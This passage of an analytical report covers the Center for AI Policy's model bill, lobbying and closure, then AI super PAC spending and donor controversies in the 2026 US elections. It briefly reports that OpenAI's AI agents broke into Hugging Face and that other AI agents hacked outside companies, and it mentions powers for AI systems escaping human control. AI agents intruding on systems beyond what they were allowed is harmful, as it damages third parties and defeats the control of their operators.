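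The group began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Much of that team left soon after the group made its first professional hires the following winter. Green-Lowe, a lawyer hired to write legislation, also ended up running the organisation, recruiting its staff and raising its money. The group did not reach ten employees until January 2025.

Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024. A revised version a year later relied more on private auditors and less on a federal agency, to try to attract Republicans. Developers of the most advanced models would have to undergo audits, and a small government office could block a model's release if it found the audit inadequate. Green-Lowe argued that voluntary evaluators had too little bargaining power to stop a company from rushing them or showing them only a prototype.

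The rest of the bill dealt with what audits might miss:

- **Liability.** If a developer, the maker of an add-on and a user together caused a catastrophe, each could owe the full damages, so the developer could not shift the blame to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue, and so could groups of victims with at least $1 billion in losses.
- **Hardware monitoring.** The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were. Wholesalers would report when they sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
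- **Emergency powers.** The government could intervene at once if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staff met the idea with "blank stares", while talk of security audits got his team invited back. But he wanted the government to be able to order a pause later, which would require it to know who held the chips.

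By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events. Green-Lowe wrote that three offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, but he kept the offices' names confidential, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the bills passed. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed supporter of one that would have spent $5 million to help laboratories verify the customers who buy their synthetic DNA.

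Congress produced two non-binding reports on AI in those years. According to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed the risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence. A former employee later wrote that nobody really knew whether CAIP's work had made a difference. CAIP aimed to have a plan and friendly contacts ready for when a disaster or a mass movement forced Congress to act, but it closed before it could test this approach.

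### Why CAIP ran out of money

In 2024, several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a single half-hour call, and Green-Lowe found money easier to get than good candidates. In 2025 the group's income fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for staff, and in May 2025 it had about $150,000, enough for little more than a month.

Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of which fund AI safety work, turned CAIP down. So did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, despite its link to CAIP's board through Soares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP more than once, announced that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations. CAIP had stopped operating by the summer.

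CAIP was partly at fault. The former employee thought it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. People who knew the funders told the employee that CAIP's particular failings had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason when it refused. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and thought other groups had become strong enough to make better use of scarce money. It also said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because of "heightened sensitivities" and their less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the bar could be met.

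Green-Lowe blamed the funders' habits. By his count, researchers outnumbered advocates three to one in American AI governance and four to one among the staff who awarded the grants. He complained that the refusals contained no scores or targets, so he could not tell how many meetings or amended bills would have been enough. That complaint is fair, but a scoring system might also have ranked CAIP low.

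A government relations worker who replied to Green-Lowe's appeal suggested another cause. The worker wrote that opponents had linked advocacy groups to their funders in a way that made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, and that coverage such as Politico's could have worried those donors. The worker did not claim to know whether such coverage had affected any decision about CAIP.

The timing counts against a direct effect on CAIP's fundraising, because Politico published its article in February 2024 and CAIP still raised money easily that year. Donors might have grown nervous later, after Cruz took up the issue and his party won the election. Open Philanthropy's "heightened sensitivities" would fit that explanation, but the phrase could equally refer to the ordinary risks of funding lobbying. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried instead that CAIP would make its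 warnings about extinction less clear to gain influence. On this evidence, bad press may have made some donors more cautious, but CAIP's own weaknesses and stronger competitors explain more.

Another reader suspected, but was not confident, that funders with ties to AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down. The reader praised Tallinn, who had funded CAIP even though he was an early investor in Anthropic.

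Green-Lowe wrote that journalists had once portrayed the movement as a "naive or corrupt pet project" of self-interested billionaires but now treated it as a defender of the public. He credited CAIP's work with reporters for the change, and counted 46 news items that featured the group. If he was right, coverage was improving just as funding ran out, which further weakens the idea that Politico drove donors away. The change was far from complete, however. In December 2024 Techdirt still presented the safety groups as a campaign by a few billionaires, and cited CAIP's plans for licensing and criminal liability as evidence that the groups had become more authoritarian.

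Only a small share of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. The former employee estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that the share was between 1 and 15 per cent. The estimate is rough because it starts from published grants, and some funders do not publish their political ones. Another person familiar with the field suggested 2.5 per cent, or about $20 million a year if total AI safety funding was $800 million. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe.

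Of the groups that survived, the CAIS Action Fund turned to national security, particularly tracking where advanced chips end up, and Americans for Responsible Innovation built the largest team in the field and worked on both present and catastrophic harms. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still drafting a comprehensive federal safety law.

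## The dispute over safety money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, soon after CAIP closed for lack of money, AI investors launched Leading the Future, a far richer organisation, to influence the 2026 congressional elections. It is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

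The safety side responded with its own super PACs. It spent more than a hundred times as much on the elections as three safety groups had spent on federal lobbying in 2023, and the argument over who was paying grew with the spending.

### The rival networks

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarding allies in both parties. The $100 million probably included pledges, because the group had raised only a little over $75 million by June 2026, according to OpenSecrets figures that the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. OpenAI said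 it had no corporate affiliation with the group and had given it nothing, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started months after Leading the Future to counter it. Its leaders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs and received $20 million from Anthropic in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections, Sledge wrote. The donation can still free other donors' money for campaign advertising.

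Some of those other donors are anonymous. Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors, according to *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* in the AI newsletter Transformer. Leading the Future's allies also had nonprofits that hid their donors, but at that point only Public First Action was passing such money to super PACs. The criticism carries some weight because Transformer is broadly sympathetic to the safety side.

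Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, relied more on people inside the technology industry. It had raised $11.7 million by mid-October for its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Some Democrats complained that it opposed members of their party and so might help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

Individuals also gave directly. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he had donated to candidates of both parties in response to Leading the Future. He didn't want AI companies to frighten politicians into silence, as he thought crypto companies had done in 2024.

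### What the totals count

The largest published total, more than $180 million, comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, a report dated 29 September 2026 by Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law. The report counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, whether or not the recipients had spent it. Because the report treats Anthropic as part of the industry, its total includes Anthropic's gifts to the safety side and cannot be used to work out which side had more money.

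Curi reported on 14 October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races since the election cycle began. Two days later, Hashim and Irwin put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million.

On those figures the safety side outspent the industry by about 70 per cent, but the industry figure covers only one network, Leading the Future. More than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had also gone to state races by August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Adding that money brings the two sides roughly level. This is still a large change from 2023, when business had hundreds of times as much lobbying money as the safety side, but it applies only to elections. AI super PACs on both sides eventually spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the technology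 writer Molly White.

### The Bores primary

Both networks spent more on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, than on any other race. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who co-authored the state's RAISE Act. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to stop him and presented this as retaliation for his work on the act. It spent a little over $8 million opposing him.

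Super PACs that favoured tough AI rules spent more than $18 million supporting him, including roughly $12 million from Public First's network, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Stan put Public First's share at about $15 million. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million on all their primaries.

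Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to help him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). On election night Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The industry had defeated Bores, its target, but gained little in policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He also supported a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

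Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money the safety movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that only losers need to spin. Leading the Future's later conduct supports Carson's view. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, and Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. But observers who spoke to Sledge thought the PACs had pulled back because the public disliked AI, a problem they would have faced even without Public First.

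### The November results

Both networks had strong records before November. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Public First Action had won every race it entered except Bores's. These records are weak evidence of influence, because AI super PACs mostly supported incumbents, who usually win. Fairshake's results show how much the choice of races matters. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

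On 3 November the Democrats won control of Congress. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network had backed in the closest races lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gave the sums for individual contests:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
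| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

The South Carolina money came from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. Stan gave a higher figure for it, $4.8 million. It was the most the industry had spent on a competitive general election race. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline".

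Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It also lost in Alabama, where it backed a Republican, and its success in Colorado came from opposing a Republican in a good year for Democrats. Party explains most of the results in the table better than AI policy does. Leading the Future had put most of its general election money into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

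The results suggest that candidates could take a hard line on AI and still win. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. He won his Senate race even though a conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

### The renewed attack on the donors

The argument about motives returned in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a series of posts that were viewed more than 170 million times, and weeks of news coverage about AI risk followed. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". His adviser David Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism,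 not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

Other articles made the case by tracing money. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner on 17 September, argued that people close to Anthropic backed organisations warning about AI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a student newspaper the following month, described political committees, philanthropies and research nonprofits working together to win public support for a slowdown.

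A Trump political adviser outside the White House also wrote a memo that circulated inside it. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, the memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the effective altruism network and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". Much of the memo was about veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, topics it did not tie directly to Dario Amodei. Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* that his critics prepared another unflattering briefing for Trump days later, ahead of a White House dinner.

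Both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists. That answers the point about ideology but not the one about money, where the critics have a stronger case than the memo made. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but organisations that scrutinise AI companies may still come to depend on those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, which was brought in by OpenAI to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents, already runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

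It is harder to show that the campaign served Anthropic in particular. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for slower development, and they had no reason to help a competitor. A slowdown could still protect all four companies from newcomers, which is the old regulatory capture argument. Trump raised almost the opposite objection, asking why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

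### Who amplified the attacks

Tyler Johnston (2026) examined the critics' campaign in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had existed for some time and spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

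The most active accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, Sacks's podcast and two other political groups that oppose strict AI rules. Johnston concluded that the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He accepted that safety groups were well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

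Johnston's evidence shows who spread the attacks, but not that anyone coordinated them. People who already disliked AI safety groups would naturally have posted more in a week when those groups dominated the news. He found active critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype. He did not run the same analysis on the safety side's posts, so his data cannot show which side's campaign was more organised.

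### Public opinion and the summer's incidents

Safety groups said their position was stronger simply because AI had become more alarming and voters had noticed. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But few were basing their vote on it. In June, Rogelberg reported that a Blue Rose Research poll of more than 6,000 people on 39 issues found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th.

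During the summer, AI agents hacked outside companies, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnston said Blue Rose found that after Coxon's resignation, AI's importance to the public had grown more in a week than in the previous year. Hashim and Irwin considered this the main reason for Leading the Future's troubles. The group reported no new donations for the third quarter and even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

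Much of the safety money arrived before the incidents, so they cannot explain where it came from. By late June, safety-minded super PACs had already spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by their opponents. The super PACs are also very unlikely to have created the public's worries. Their largest effort was in a single Manhattan district, and most of the AI-funded advertisements that researchers catalogued in 2026 did not discuss AI, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. Critics can more plausibly point to philanthropic grants, which paid for years of research and advocacy on AI risk and may have shaped how journalists and politicians interpreted the incidents.

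Much of the anger at AI companies also had little to do with the safety groups' main concern. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. On midterm election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.
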